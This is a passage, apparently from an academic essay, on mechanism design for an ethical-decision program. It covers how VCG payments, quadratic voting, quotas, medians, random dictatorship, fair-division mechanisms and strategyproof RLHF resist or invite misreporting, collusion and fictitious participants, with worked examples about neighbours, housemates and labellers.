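In this case the agreement only costs the system revenue. It does more harm if the trumpet is worth £80 to Ann, because A is then the right decision by £35. If everyone reported honestly, she would get the trumpet and pay £45. If Bo and Cy each report −£100, B wins by £120 and again nobody pays. Ann could still win by reporting more than £200, but she would have to pay £200.

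Bo does take a risk by reporting −100. If Cy goes back to her honest −25, B still wins, but Bo becomes pivotal and pays 55 for quiet worth 20 to him. Cy, however, pays nothing whether she keeps the agreement or breaks it, so she has no reason to break it. A person's own report never raises the price of what she gets, which makes honesty safe but also means that a colluder gains nothing by leaving the agreement.

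Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, reports that economists widely believe sensitivity to collusion and fraud is VCG's greatest weakness in collective decisions, and notes that two colluders are enough to exploit this weakness.

Someone without an accomplice can invent one. Suppose the trumpet is again worth £30 to Ann, and she registers a fictitious neighbour, Di. Ann and Di each report +50, so the total is 100 − 45 = 55 and A wins. Removing either one's report would still leave a total of 5, so neither pays. Ann gets £30 worth of practice for nothing, while Bo and Cy lose £45 worth of quiet. This works only if the reports are large enough. If Ann reports her true +30 and Di reports +20, A still wins, but both are pivotal and they pay £25 and £15. The total of £40 is more than the practice is worth to Ann.

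An invented participant is more dependable than a real accomplice, because Ann controls both reports. The defence is to know who the participants are, which is easy among three neighbours but much harder in an online system where anyone can open an account. In JEREMY, Ann would only have to type another name. If Bo invents people too, the result again depends on who enters the largest numbers.

### The money that has to leave

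The £15 that Bo and Cy pay can't simply go back to the group, because the refund would give Ann a new reason to exaggerate, which the mechanism had removed. Suppose the three neighbours share the money equally, so that each gets £5. If Ann then reports +44, B still wins, by 1, but Bo's payment rises from £5 to £19 and Cy's from £10 to £24. Ann's share of the refund rises from £5 to about £14.33.

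Changing the payment formula doesn't avoid this. According to d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that any strategyproof mechanism that always picks the option with the highest total must use payments of one general form. Each person receives the others' reported total, less an amount that her own report can't affect. In VCG, that amount is the highest total the others could have reached without her. These payments generally don't add up to zero, and the known exceptions require utility functions of a particular quadratic type.

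The neighbours can give the £15 to a charity that none of them cares about. That keeps the incentives intact, but a utilitarian should count the £15 as a cost to the group. For large groups the cost may be small. Green and Laffont showed that the expected budget imbalance can become negligible as the number of people grows, if there are two options and people's values are sampled at random from a continuous distribution, but this result is little help to a group of three.

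### What a pound measures

A utilitarian program needs a common unit for Ann's gains and Bo's. VCG uses money, and that choice also affects how much each person's gains count. It assumes that a person's payoff is the decision's value to her plus or minus the payment, so an extra pound is worth the same to her however much she has already paid and whichever option wins. This is a fair approximation when the sums are small relative to her income.

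Willingness to pay is a poor way to compare utility between people. Suppose Ann is a student who would pay £30 for her practice, but £90 if she earned what Cy earns, though her pleasure would be the same in both cases. VCG chooses B if she reports £30 and A if she reports £90, so the decision depends on her income even though everybody has told the truth. Lalley and Weyl (2018) similarly say in *Quadratic Voting* that relying on real money may be unjust where wealth is unequal.

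A designer could correct for this by adding a weight for poverty or bad luck, as in the luck-weighted version of JEREMY, and dividing each person's bill by their weight. The proof that people do best by reporting honestly still works, as long as the weight is fixed in advance. If Ann has a weight of 2, her 30 counts as 60 against 45, so A wins and she pays 45/2, or £22.50.

VCG can make people honest about what an option is worth to them, but it gives them no reason to be honest about their luck when their own reports of it set their weights. With her true weight of 1, Ann would get B. If she claims enough misfortune to double her weight, she gets practice worth £30 for £22.50, and with a weight of 3 she would pay only £15. A higher weight makes her figures count for more and also makes influence cheaper, so she has two reasons to exaggerate her misfortune and nothing to discourage her.

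### Payments that balance on average

In 1979 d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet proposed payments that leave no surplus, but these secure honesty only in the weaker Bayesian sense, when each person expects the others to be honest. Ann's payment depends on the average effect that a report like hers would have on the others, given how often each value occurs, rather than on the loss her report actually causes. Economists call these *expected-externality payments*. Each person receives the expected benefit that their report brings the others, or pays the expected loss. The others fund what that person receives, or divide what that person pays, in equal shares, so the payments always add up to zero.

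In a case with only Ann and Bo, everyone knows that Ann would gain either 30 or 10 from A, with equal chances, and that Bo would lose either 20 or 40, also with equal chances. A is the right decision only when Ann would gain 30 and Bo would lose 20.

| Ann's gain from A | Bo's loss from A | Decision | Ann pays Bo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | A | 25 |
| 30 | 40 | B | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | B | 15 |
| 10 | 40 | B | 0 |

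Ann owes 10 whenever she reports 30, because that report has an even chance of causing Bo a loss of 20. She owes another 15 whenever Bo reports the smaller loss, because his report has an even chance of giving her something worth 30. Her own report affects only the 10. If A is worth 30 to her, reporting 30 gives her an even chance of getting it, which is worth 15 on average, for a charge of 10. If A is worth only 10 to her, reporting 30 gains her 5 on average for the same charge, so she is better off telling the truth. The same reasoning applies to Bo, and all the money stays between the two of them.

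Now suppose Ann has reason to think there is only a one-in-four chance that Bo's loss is 20. Reporting 30 honestly would bring her an expected benefit of £7.50 for a charge of £10, so she does better to report 10. The mechanism fails because it based the charge on even chances, which she no longer believes in. Ann may also have reason not to take part at all. If A is worth only 10 to her, she never gets it, yet pays Bo £15 half the time, so she would stay out and leave the evenings quiet if she could.

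d’Aspremont and Gérard-Varet were open about how much this asks. Their main version requires that what a person believes about the others does not depend on her own value, which they call very restrictive, since it implies that everyone's beliefs are common knowledge. They also prove that a weaker condition is enough when each person has only a finite number of possible values. Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, extends the mechanism to a population whose values all depend on a shared shock, and still balances the budget. But he finds that fully efficient decisions and a balanced budget are incompatible with even a weak requirement of robustness. Weyl adds that two colluders can defeat these payments too.

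A hospital system that has handled thousands of similar cases might have data on how often each value occurs. For a one-off ethical decision about an unfamiliar situation, it is unclear where these frequencies would come from or why everyone would agree on them.

### Waiting and effort

A system can also require time or effort from applicants instead of money. Economists call a burden that benefits nobody else an *ordeal*, and *Strategic sorting* (Zeckhauser, 2020) identifies waiting as the most common one in health care. *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) illustrates how ordeals work with two applicants for a benefit, one of whom would gain 100 units of utility from it and the other only 10. If the effort of qualifying takes away 11 units, the second applicant stays away and the first still gains 89. The ordeal separates the two without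 either having to report or prove a utility value.

The same idea can work against people who hide their income. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine a transfer of $5,000 to people who report an income of $1,000. The intended recipients spend $2,000 on cheap housing. Impostors, who hide another $9,000 of income, spend $4,000 on better housing. If the programme replaces $2,000 of the cash with cheap housing of the same value, the intended recipients lose nothing, while the impostors get something they value at less than $2,000. This is less harsh than making people queue, but it requires finding something that the two groups value differently.

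An ordeal has to burden impostors much more, relative to what they would gain, than it burdens the people the benefit is meant for. Bad luck often has the opposite effect, because it makes the ordeal harder to bear. If a four-hour queue is a burden of 11 units for a healthy applicant and 110 for an applicant with severe back pain, the second will stay at home when the benefit is worth 100 to her. Nichols and Zeckhauser accept that any workable set of restrictions will let in some impostors and turn away some of the people it should help. An ordeal sorts people by what they expect to gain and how easily they can bear it, not by how unlucky they have been.

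Hartline and Roughgarden (2008), in *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning*, studied mechanisms whose payments benefit no one, such as delays in a computer network, and asked when the better decision is worth the waste. Suppose two people value an item at v₁ and v₂, with v₁ the larger, and only one can have it. An auction in which the winner pays the loser's value gives the item to the person who values it more but wastes v₂, leaving v₁ − v₂. A lottery wastes nothing and yields (v₁ + v₂)/2 on average, so it is better whenever v₁ is less than three times v₂. With values of 30 and 20, the auction leaves 10 and the lottery leaves 25 on average.

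For larger groups whose values come independently from one known distribution, whether a lottery or the wasteful auction does better depends on how common very high values are. The hazard rate measures this by comparing the frequency of people at a given value with the number who value the item more. If this rate never falls as values rise, extreme values are rare, and Hartline and Roughgarden prove that no mechanism of this kind can beat a plain lottery, so there is no reason to ask people for their values. If the rate falls, a few people value the item far more than the rest, and the auction does better than the lottery despite the waste. With *n* people competing for identical items, the best such mechanism always keeps at least a share of the order of 1/log *n* of what money payments could achieve.

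These results assume that the designer knows how much each unit of delay burdens each person. A queue reveals that Ann would wait four hours and Bo three, but not whether an hour's wait is harder on Ann than on Bo. If the system asks them, their answers are also self-reported and carry the same risk of manipulation. Ordeals can work in a one-off decision because they need no history, but only when there is time to wait and the people with the strongest claims are able to do so.

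### Quadratic voting

In *quadratic voting*, people buy votes, and *v* votes cost v² credits. Lalley and Weyl give everyone a stock of "voice credits", instead of money, to spend across many decisions. Suppose Ann would give up V credits to get A instead of B, and thinks each extra vote raises A's chance of winning by *p*. Then *v* votes bring her an expected gain of pVv credits and cost v², so she does best to buy pV/2 votes. If everyone has the same *p*, people buy votes in proportion to how much they care, and the side with the higher total value wins.

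If the trumpet values are in credits and *p* is 0.2, Ann buys 3 votes for A, while Bo buys 2 against and Cy buys 2.5 against. B, the option with the higher total value, wins by 1.5 votes. Under other pricing rules, votes would not be proportional to values. If votes cost the cube of their number, the votes each person bought would be proportional to the square root of V, and Ann would lose to Bo and Cy even if her value were 50 against their combined 45. If the exponent were 1.5, votes would be proportional to the square of V, and she would win with a value of only 35. Lalley and Weyl prove that, under their assumptions, the quadratic price is the only one that gives the right result in every case.

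One of those assumptions is that people will face enough further decisions to make unspent credits worth keeping. In a one-off decision, unspent credits are worthless. If Ann, Bo and Cy each have 100 credits and nothing else to spend them on, each buys 10 votes and the result is an ordinary majority vote. Using money instead would restore the incentive to hold back, but also the advantage of the rich. The other main assumption, that everyone sees the same chance of swinging the result, is reasonable in a large electorate but doubtful among three neighbours. In a model where voters draw their values independently from a known distribution, Lalley and Weyl find that losses shrink in proportion to 1/N as the population N grows. They advise against high-stakes political use without more experiments on a smaller scale.

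Participants can still gain by colluding, but in a different way. Ten votes cost one person 100 credits but cost two people only 50 between them, so Ann again benefits from inventing a participant who arrives with her own credits. Using figures based on California's 2008 referendum on gay marriage, Weyl estimates that between three and seven colluders could do real damage if nobody suspected them, which he admits is hardly better than VCG's two. However, members of a conspiracy may gain by breaking it. In an evenly balanced contest, each would like to buy fewer votes than promised and let the others spend their credits. In a lopsided contest, he estimates that a group would need nearly 100 people for none of them to want to desert. He reaches these figures by approximation and says he has not proved them rigorously.

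### Quotas of strong claims

Under a quota, people give up influence over other decisions instead of paying money. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, link many similar decisions and require each person's reports across the whole set to match how often the different values normally occur. Someone who feels strongly about a quarter of such decisions, on average, must claim to feel strongly about exactly a quarter of the set.

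Suppose Ann and Bo face ten decisions and disagree about all of them. Getting their way is worth 3 to them on a decision they feel strongly about and 1 on any other, and each feels strongly about three decisions in ten on average. The stronger claim wins, and ties are settled by a coin toss. Without a quota on strong claims, both would claim to feel strongly every time, and every decision would be settled by a coin toss. Now suppose a quota limits each of them to three strong claims, and Ann feels strongly about decisions 1, 4 and 8 and Bo about 2, 4 and 9.

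| Decisions | Who feels strongly | Result if both are honest | Combined value with the quota | Combined value by coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 8 | Ann | Ann wins | 6 | 4 |
| 2 and 9 | Bo | Bo wins | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | Both | Coin | 3 | 3 |
| The other five | Neither | Coin | 5 | 5 |
| **All ten** | | | **20** | **16** |

Ann and Bo each expect 10 instead of 8. Ann could move a strong claim from decision 8 to decision 3, which matters less to her. A strong claim raises her chance of winning by 50 percentage points, from 50% to 100% if Bo's claim is mild and from 0% to 50% if his is strong. By moving it, she would lose 1.5 on decision 8 and gain 0.5 on decision 3, so she leaves it where it is. In this small example, that holds whatever Bo does. In more complicated ones, it holds only if she also expects much the same from the others in every decision.

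The method avoids interpersonal comparison because Ann reports only which of her decisions matter more to her than others, but it still forces some false reports. Over ten decisions, the chance that she feels strongly about exactly three is about 27%, and on average she has to mislabel about 1.1 of the ten. Over 1,000 decisions she would mislabel about 12, a little over 1%. This fits Jackson and Sonnenschein's general result that the share of forced lies falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of decisions. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) later corrected a bound in the definition of near-honesty, and the theorem still holds with a looser bound. The gains from collusion also vanish as the number of decisions grows. With more than two people, though, the mechanism needs an extra step that replaces a group's reports with random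 ones if their pattern looks wrong.

Quotas can also apply to luck. Jackson and Sonnenschein cite a 1982 model by Robert Townsend as a forerunner. In it, a person whose income varies by chance shares the risk with someone whose income is steady. The person with the varying income is tempted to report a bad year every year, and limiting how often she may report one comes close to the ideal arrangement.

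That works because her bad years come independently and at a known rate. Much of the misfortune that concerns luck egalitarians isn't like this. Someone with a chronic illness may have a strong claim in all ten decisions, and a quota of three would make them understate seven. A person with an easy life would get the same three strong claims. A quota doesn't help with a one-off decision because, as Jackson and Sonnenschein point out, someone with only one decision to influence would always claim to feel strongly.

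## What theory offers without payments

A program that can't charge people can still remove the gain from lying by using less of what they enter. Drawing lots uses none of it, and a majority vote between two options uses only which option each person prefers. Several rules use more of it and are still strategyproof, at least under certain conditions.

### Taking the median

Suppose five people must settle how much weight, from 0 to 100, a program should give to bad luck when it ranks applicants for home help. They want weights of 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90. If everyone is honest and the program takes the mean, the weight is 48. The person who wants 60 thinks this is too low and can raise it to 56 by reporting 100. The person who wants 40 thinks it is too high and can lower it to exactly 40 by reporting 0.

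The median, or middle report, is 40. It stays at 40 if the person at 60 reports 100, because she was already above the middle. She can move it only by reporting less than 40, which would take it further from 60. People below 40 can only move the median up, away from the values they want, and the person at 40 already has what she wants.

Ratings work the same way. Jameson, Hackl and Kleinbauer, in *Evaluation of Automatically Designed Mechanisms*, describe a reviewer who thinks a conference paper deserves 3 out of 5 and sees that two colleagues have given it 4. With her 3, the average rounds up to 4, so she changes her rating to 1, which brings the average down to 3. She may sincerely believe she is correcting the result. If the median is used instead of the average, the paper gets 4 whether she enters 3 or 1.

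Switching to the median isn't necessarily worse by utilitarian standards. If each of the five people loses one unit for every point between the result and their ideal, the losses add up to 100 at the median and 108 at the mean. If losses grow with the square of the distance, the total is lower at the mean, at 3,080 against 3,400. But the mean is 48 only if people report their ideals honestly. If all five enter whatever serves them best, the three with the lowest ideals enter 0, the other two enter 100, and the mean is also 40. Neither rule gives more weight to people who care more, so the median is still 40 even if the person at 90 is seriously ill and the others are barely interested.

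In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin showed that the median is strategyproof when preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each person has one favourite point on the line and likes a result less the further it moves from that point in either direction. He also showed that any strategyproof rule that uses only people's favourite points and treats everyone alike amounts to taking the median of their reports together with some values the designer fixed in advance. If the designer adds two 0s and two 100s to the five reports, the result is still 40. Adding four 100s instead makes the result 90, the highest report, and that rule is also strategyproof.

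To use the median, the designer doesn't need to know how steeply anyone's satisfaction falls away from the peak. Jameson and colleagues contrast the median with rules that a computer finds by searching for the best strategyproof rule for a particular setting. Such a rule depends on the utility function the designer assumed, and people may be able to manipulate it if their real utilities have a slightly different shape.

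The median can reward lying if someone's preferences have two peaks. Suppose the person at 90 thinks luck should count for a lot or hardly at all, because a middling weight creates paperwork without helping anyone much. She likes 90 best, but she prefers 30 to 40. The median is 40 if she reports 90 and 30 if she reports 0, so she does better by lying.

### Setting several weights at once

Most programs need more than one weight. A designer could take the median for each factor separately, which is strategyproof if the program can set each factor independently and nobody's view of one factor depends on the level of another. The designer can't count on either condition when the factors have to share 100 points.

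For example, Ann, Bo and Cy each divide 100 points among need, bad luck and time spent waiting. The program takes the median for each factor and scales the three medians up to total 100.

| | Need | Luck | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's true weights | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Bo's report | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Cy's report | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Medians if Ann is honest | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| **Final weights if Ann is honest** | **28.6** | **28.6** | **42.9** |
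| Medians if Ann reports 80, 10, 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| **Final weights if Ann reports 80, 10, 10** | **40** | **20** | **40** |

Ann can't raise the median for need, because Bo and Cy both want less of it than she does. But she can lower the other two medians, which increases need's final weight after rescaling. All three final weights are then closer to her true ones.

A person can gain by misreporting even without a fixed total. Suppose Ann thinks need and luck should together count for about 100, because bad luck often shows up as need, and would ideally give each 50. If the others hold need down to 30, she would like luck to be 70. Her honest report for luck is 50, but reporting 70 would serve her better.

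### What a ranking leaves out

Another way to use less information is to collect ordinal reports, in which people only rank the options. They can't exaggerate how strongly they feel, but they may still have reason to lie about the order, since the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rankings of three or more options. The system also loses information about intensity, even when everyone is honest.

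*Distortion* measures that loss as the highest total utility any option offers, divided by the total utility of the option the rule selects. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost. Suppose Ann and Bo each value A at 2 and B at 1, while Cy values A at 0 and B at 10. The totals are 4 for A and 12 for B. A majority vote selects A, so the distortion is 12/4, or 3. If Cy valued B at 1,000, the three rankings would be the same, but the distortion would be about 250.

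Restricting people's values limits the distortion. If each person's values for the two options must add up to 1, everyone who prefers A values it at 1/2 or more. When a majority prefers A, it therefore has more than a quarter of the total value and B has less than three quarters, so the distortion is always below 3. Under Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen's 0-to-1 convention, which treats everyone as having the same amount at stake, the distortion is exactly 1.

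### Random dictatorship

Under a *random dictatorship*, the system draws one person by lot and selects the option that person names as their favourite. If Ann is drawn, she gets the option she named, and otherwise her report makes no difference. She therefore has no reason to name anything except her true favourite, however many options there are.

In the house example from the first section, Ana and Chloe both like Ana's move best and Ben prefers his own. Ana therefore gets the room with probability two thirds, and the average total is (1.3 + 1.3 + 0.5)/3, or 1.03. The best total is 1.3, so the distortion is about 1.26. The shared study cannot be chosen, even though it is everyone's second choice.

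If there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order, few other rules are both strategyproof and sensible. In papers published in 1977 and 1978, Gibbard extended his theorem to lotteries. He showed that a strategyproof rule that turns rankings into chances of winning must be a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either uses only one person's report or can select only two options. If the rule must also select any option that everybody ranks first, the only possible rule is random dictatorship. Aanund Hylland reached the same conclusion in 1980 for rules that collect cardinal reports.

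Hylland's result depends on that last requirement about unanimous favourites. Without it, a designer could pick one person at random and offer her a choice between C for certain and a coin toss between A and B. If A is worth 1 to her and B is worth 0, she will take C if it is worth more than 0.5 and the coin toss if C is worth less. Her honest choice therefore depends on the strength of her preferences. But this rule can't guarantee A even when everyone likes A best.

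A rule that uses chance isn't automatically strategyproof. Jameson and colleagues describe MusicFX, which chose music for a fitness centre. Members rated 91 genres, and the program added up the squared ratings of whoever was exercising and converted the totals into selection probabilities. During the trial, its designers saw members change their ratings in response to the music playing and the other people in the room.

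Jameson and colleagues also raise practical objections to lotteries. Someone has to hold the draw at a definite time, and nobody may change a report afterwards. Otherwise, a disappointed person could make a trivial change in the hope of winning a new draw. An ethical adviser also has to give reasons, and Ana may not accept "the draw went to Ben" as a reason.

In theory, random dictatorship can be extremely wasteful. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that its worst-case distortion has no upper limit in their model. The loss is greatest when a few people feel very strongly and a large majority feels mildly the other way, because the draw usually favours the majority. They also use real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, driverless-car dilemmas and the answers of language models to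 estimate the loss. In all four datasets, random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible total, because that pattern of preferences did not arise.

This is encouraging, but the food data came from only 19 people, and the method infers how strongly each person feels from how consistently they choose. A person who cares deeply about kidney patients and finds the choices agonising might answer inconsistently, and the model would treat her as nearly indifferent.

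### Keeping the numbers honest by withholding goods

When a system divides goods instead of choosing a single option, it can keep cardinal reports honest by withholding some of the goods. *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2012) starts from the *proportionally fair* allocation, which, with equal weights, maximises the product of everyone's values. If Ann multiplies all her figures by ten, every product grows tenfold and the best allocation stays the same. So she can't gain by exaggerating all her values by the same factor, and the system needs no common unit for comparing her with Bo.

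A person can still gain by misreporting how much she values one good relative to another. Suppose Ann and Bo share 40 hours of transport and 40 hours of home help. All the transport is worth 75 to Ann and all the help is worth 25, while Bo's values are the reverse. If both are honest, Ann gets the transport and Bo gets the help, so each receives a share they value at 75. If Bo stays honest but Ann reports 40 for transport and 60 for help, the product of the reported values of their shares is highest when Ann gets all the transport and a sixth of the help, which is worth about 79 to her.

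Cole and colleagues' *partial allocation mechanism* removes this gain in three steps:

1. It finds the proportionally fair allocation.
2. For each person, it divides the product of the others' values in that allocation by the product they would have if that person were absent.
3. It gives the person that fraction of her share and discards the rest.

With only two people, the product of the others' values is Bo's value. That value would be 100 without Ann and is 75 with her, so Ann keeps 75% of her share, or 30 hours of transport.

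| | Ann is honest | Ann reports 40 and 60 |
|---|---|---|
| What Ann's full share is worth to her | 75 | 79.2 |
| What Bo's full share is worth to him | 75 | 62.5 |
| Fraction of her share that Ann keeps | 75% | 62.5% |
| **What Ann ends up with** | **56.3** | **49.5** |

The proof resembles the one for VCG. Ann receives her own value multiplied by the product of the others' values, divided by a number that her report can't affect. The mechanism chooses the allocation that maximizes this multiplied figure according to the reports, so she does best by reporting truthfully. The discarded hours function as a payment, as Cole and colleagues note.

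They prove that everyone keeps at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the value of their proportionally fair share, and that no strategyproof mechanism can guarantee everyone more than half of that value. In the example, 10 hours of each service go to nobody. The result is slightly better than splitting both services equally, which would give Ann and Bo 50 each without asking them anything. If they had identical values, however, each would get only 25, compared with 50 from the equal split. *Fair Division with Bounded Sharing* (2019) describes a later mechanism by Cole and colleagues for two people, which runs partial allocation and another rule, then uses the result with the higher total. It is also strategyproof and reaches at least two thirds of the best total.

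Less goes to waste when many people compete for a few items. Cole and colleagues designed a second mechanism for such cases. They had in mind the Czechoslovak privatisation of the early 1990s, in which citizens used vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms. The mechanism's guarantee depends on what the items would cost if everyone had the same budget of play money. If every item would cost at least ten people's entire budgets, each person gets at least 10/11 of the value of their fair share.

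These guarantees assume that goods divide smoothly. In the basic version, half of a share must be worth half as much, which is plausible for hours of cleaning but not for a course of antibiotics. For items that can't be split, *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2017) identifies every strategyproof rule that gives two people all the items, assuming that each person's values for the items add up. All these rules combine two procedures. In one, people choose their favourite bundle from a list that the rule sets in advance. In the other, they may swap particular bundles if both want to. Neither procedure compares how much the two people value the items.

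Partial allocation doesn't solve the problem of self-reported luck either. The mechanism can give each person a weight, which could reflect priority or misfortune. But Cole and colleagues assume that the designer sets these weights, because the mechanism can't get people to report them honestly.

### Training a language model on several people's feedback

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People called labellers compare pairs of responses and say which they prefer. The developers use these comparisons to estimate how much reward each kind of response should get, and then train the model to produce responses with higher reward. If the labellers disagree about how the model should behave, each has a reason to give answers that shift the reward toward the behaviour they prefer.

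*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a problem of mechanism design. In the paper's model, each of *k* labellers values a response as a weighted sum of its measurable features, using their own personal weights. Each labeller judges a fixed set of *n* pairs of responses, but may answer as if their weights were different. The aim is to maximise the labellers' average value.

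The simplest example has two labellers and two responses. The first labeller cares only about brevity and the second only about detail. Response *a* scores 1/2 on both features, while response *b* scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on detail. If both labellers are honest, *a* wins by 1 to 3/4. If the first labeller answers as if she disliked detail as much as she likes brevity, she cancels out the second labeller's weight on detail. Response *b* then wins by 3/4 to 1/2, which raises the first labeller's value from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers the second's from 1/2 to 0. In a similar example, the same lie defeats a method that protects the worst-off labeller, because it makes *a* appear worthless to the first labeller.

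One strategic labeller can do far more damage than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which all labellers but one value a feature that only response *a* has. Response *b* has a little of something the remaining labeller wants and a lot of a feature that nobody cares about. By claiming to care intensely about that irrelevant feature, she makes *b* win, and the others lose almost everything while she gains almost nothing. The attack works because the reporting scale lets her claim a weight as large as all the others' weights combined. Requiring every labeller's weights to have the same overall size would stop this particular attack in a large group, but Feffer and colleagues' model shows that such a limit doesn't remove the incentive to lie.

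Making RLHF fully strategyproof can also greatly reduce the value of its results. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with *k* labellers, any strategyproof method achieves in the worst case at most 1/*k* of the best possible average value, however much data it has. Random dictatorship shows how a loss of this size can arise. Suppose ten labellers each have a different favourite response, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and all share a second choice worth 0.9 to each of them. The shared choice has a total value of 9, but random dictatorship always picks somebody's favourite, which has a total value of 1. As the shared choice's value to each labeller approaches 1, its total approaches ten times what random dictatorship achieves.

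To avoid this loss, they propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof, the *pessimistic median of MLEs*. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that best explains a labeller's answers. The method estimates each labeller's weights, with a range of plausible values around each estimate. It then takes the median weight across labellers for each feature, and does this for every plausible combination of weights. Finally, it chooses the policy, meaning the model's overall way of responding, whose worst result across these medians is best.

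Taking a separate median for each feature could be manipulated when Ann, Bo and Cy had to share out 100 points. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the model can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. This is a strong assumption, since a response can hardly be both very short and very detailed. They also assume that the designer knows the relevant features and that each labeller's values depend on them linearly.

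If the reported weights were known exactly, the method would be strategyproof under these assumptions. With limited data, an honest labeller who mildly likes a feature might appear to dislike it, so she has some reason to exaggerate. The most she can gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so quadrupling the number of comparisons halves it. The comparisons also have to be varied enough to provide information about any policy that could result from a lie, while ordinary RLHF guarantees need good data only about the best policy. Exaggeration of this kind does little harm, because it doesn't turn a like into a dislike.

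The limit on lost welfare has two parts. One shrinks as the number of labellers grows, and the other is proportional to *k*/√*n*, where *k* is the number of labellers and *n* is the number of comparisons each one makes. If the number of labellers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

The first part of this limit seems to need a further assumption. Because the model can move each feature independently, only the sign of the median matters, so with perfect data the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. Suppose 70% of labellers give a feature a weight of −1 and 30% give it +10. The average weight is +2.3, so a utilitarian would want more of the feature, but the method would choose less because the median is −1. Adding labellers in the same proportions doesn't change this. Kleine Buening and colleagues' proof treats the median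 as approaching the average in large groups, which is true when opinions are spread symmetrically but not in this example.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also limits what people can gain by lying without eliminating it. It proposes a method meant to give each group influence in proportion to its size. In its model, each group cares only about how likely the system is to give that group's favourite response. Groups do best to name their favourite truthfully, though they may still gain a limited amount by misreporting the rest of their preferences.

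Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's comparisons without tracking who made them. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the learned reward then behaves like the *Borda rule*, which gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above another option. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that labellers can have reason to misreport under this rule. Suppose three labellers prefer response A to B and B to B′, a slightly worse copy of B. Two others rank B first, B′ second and A last. B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If two of A's supporters falsely put B′ above B, B drops to 5 points and A wins.

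Wojtowicz and colleagues find a special case in which pooled RLHF is strategyproof. If labellers answer with complete consistency and the trained model meets the same mix of questions as they did, its effects on people's welfare match those of a separate vote on each question. This is consistent with the Borda example because their model chooses between only two responses at a time, and does so partly at random. The Borda rule picks one winner from a longer list, which gives people a reason to lie about the options in between. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that a single model can at least approximately reproduce the average effects of a random dictatorship, so nobody has to draw lots to pick the dictator.

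### Who is asked, and about what

Under a strategyproof rule, people do best by reporting honestly, but the rule doesn't stop anyone from changing who is asked or which options they are offered. If the designer of the home-help program invites two more people who favour a luck weight of 90, the median rises from 40 to 60. Leaving out the people who favour 20 and 30 instead would also raise it to 60, and in both cases every report may be honest. Under random dictatorship among five people, Ann has a one in five chance of deciding, and registering one fictitious person raises her chance to two in six.

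Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, divides these decisions into standing (who counts), measurement (how the system finds out what they value) and aggregation (how it combines the answers). Someone can manipulate standing by counting only allies, or measurement by asking loaded questions. In his most extreme example, an actor kills everyone with rival values, so a system that follows the values of living people adopts the killer's.

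The list of options is just as open to manipulation. In the Borda example, A beats B by three votes to two when B′ is absent. Adding B′ makes B win without any labeller changing their mind or lying. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that this problem is especially natural for language models, which can easily generate many versions of essentially the same answer.

Choosing the rule also gives a designer power. The same five honest reports give a luck weight of 40 under the median, 48 under the mean and 90 under the maximum, so a designer who has a good idea of people's views could pick the rule that gives the result she wants. Baum argues that designers can't settle such questions by consulting society's combined values, because those values depend on how the designers settle the questions. He adds that some ways of influencing the outcome are legitimate, such as teaching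 people moral philosophy, so a system needs a separate ethical standard to tell good influence from bad.

Wojtowicz and colleagues say that the weights and limits in their framework "concentrate power in whoever sets them". They add that pooled RLHF already assigns such weights, since a developer who chooses the labellers also chooses whose views count. They leave open who should make that choice.

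## What theory offers through checking reports

Mechanisms that use payments, medians or lotteries can make truthful reporting the best strategy even if nobody learns whether a report was true. A system can also check reports against evidence, but the available evidence varies considerably between inputs.

People can eventually check a likelihood against what happens. If Bo reports that his boiler will very likely fail this winter, everyone can see by spring whether it did. One winter can't prove "very likely" wrong, but over many forecasts someone who uses the words loosely will do worse than someone who doesn't. Much brute luck leaves records, such as a diagnosis or a redundancy letter, which show what happened but often not whether the person chose the risk. Felt pleasure leaves the least evidence. Ana's housemates might notice that she looks rested in her new room, but nothing they could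 observe would settle whether her pleasure is a 2 or a 1. JEREMY's likelihoods are no easier to check, because they are likelihoods of pleasure. If Ana says she will very likely love the room, only she will know whether she does.

### Audits and fines

Suppose a false report gains someone *g* if nobody detects it. With probability *p* an auditor does detect it, and the person then loses the gain and pays a fine *f*. The expected profit from lying is (1 − p)g − pf, so lying doesn't pay if

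pf ≥ (1 − p)g, or equivalently p ≥ g/(g + f)

If a lie gains 100 and the fine is 400, the probability of catching it, *p*, must be at least 100/500, or 0.2, to make lying unprofitable. Without a fine, the auditor would have to catch every lie. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968, made the probability and size of punishment central to the economics of crime.

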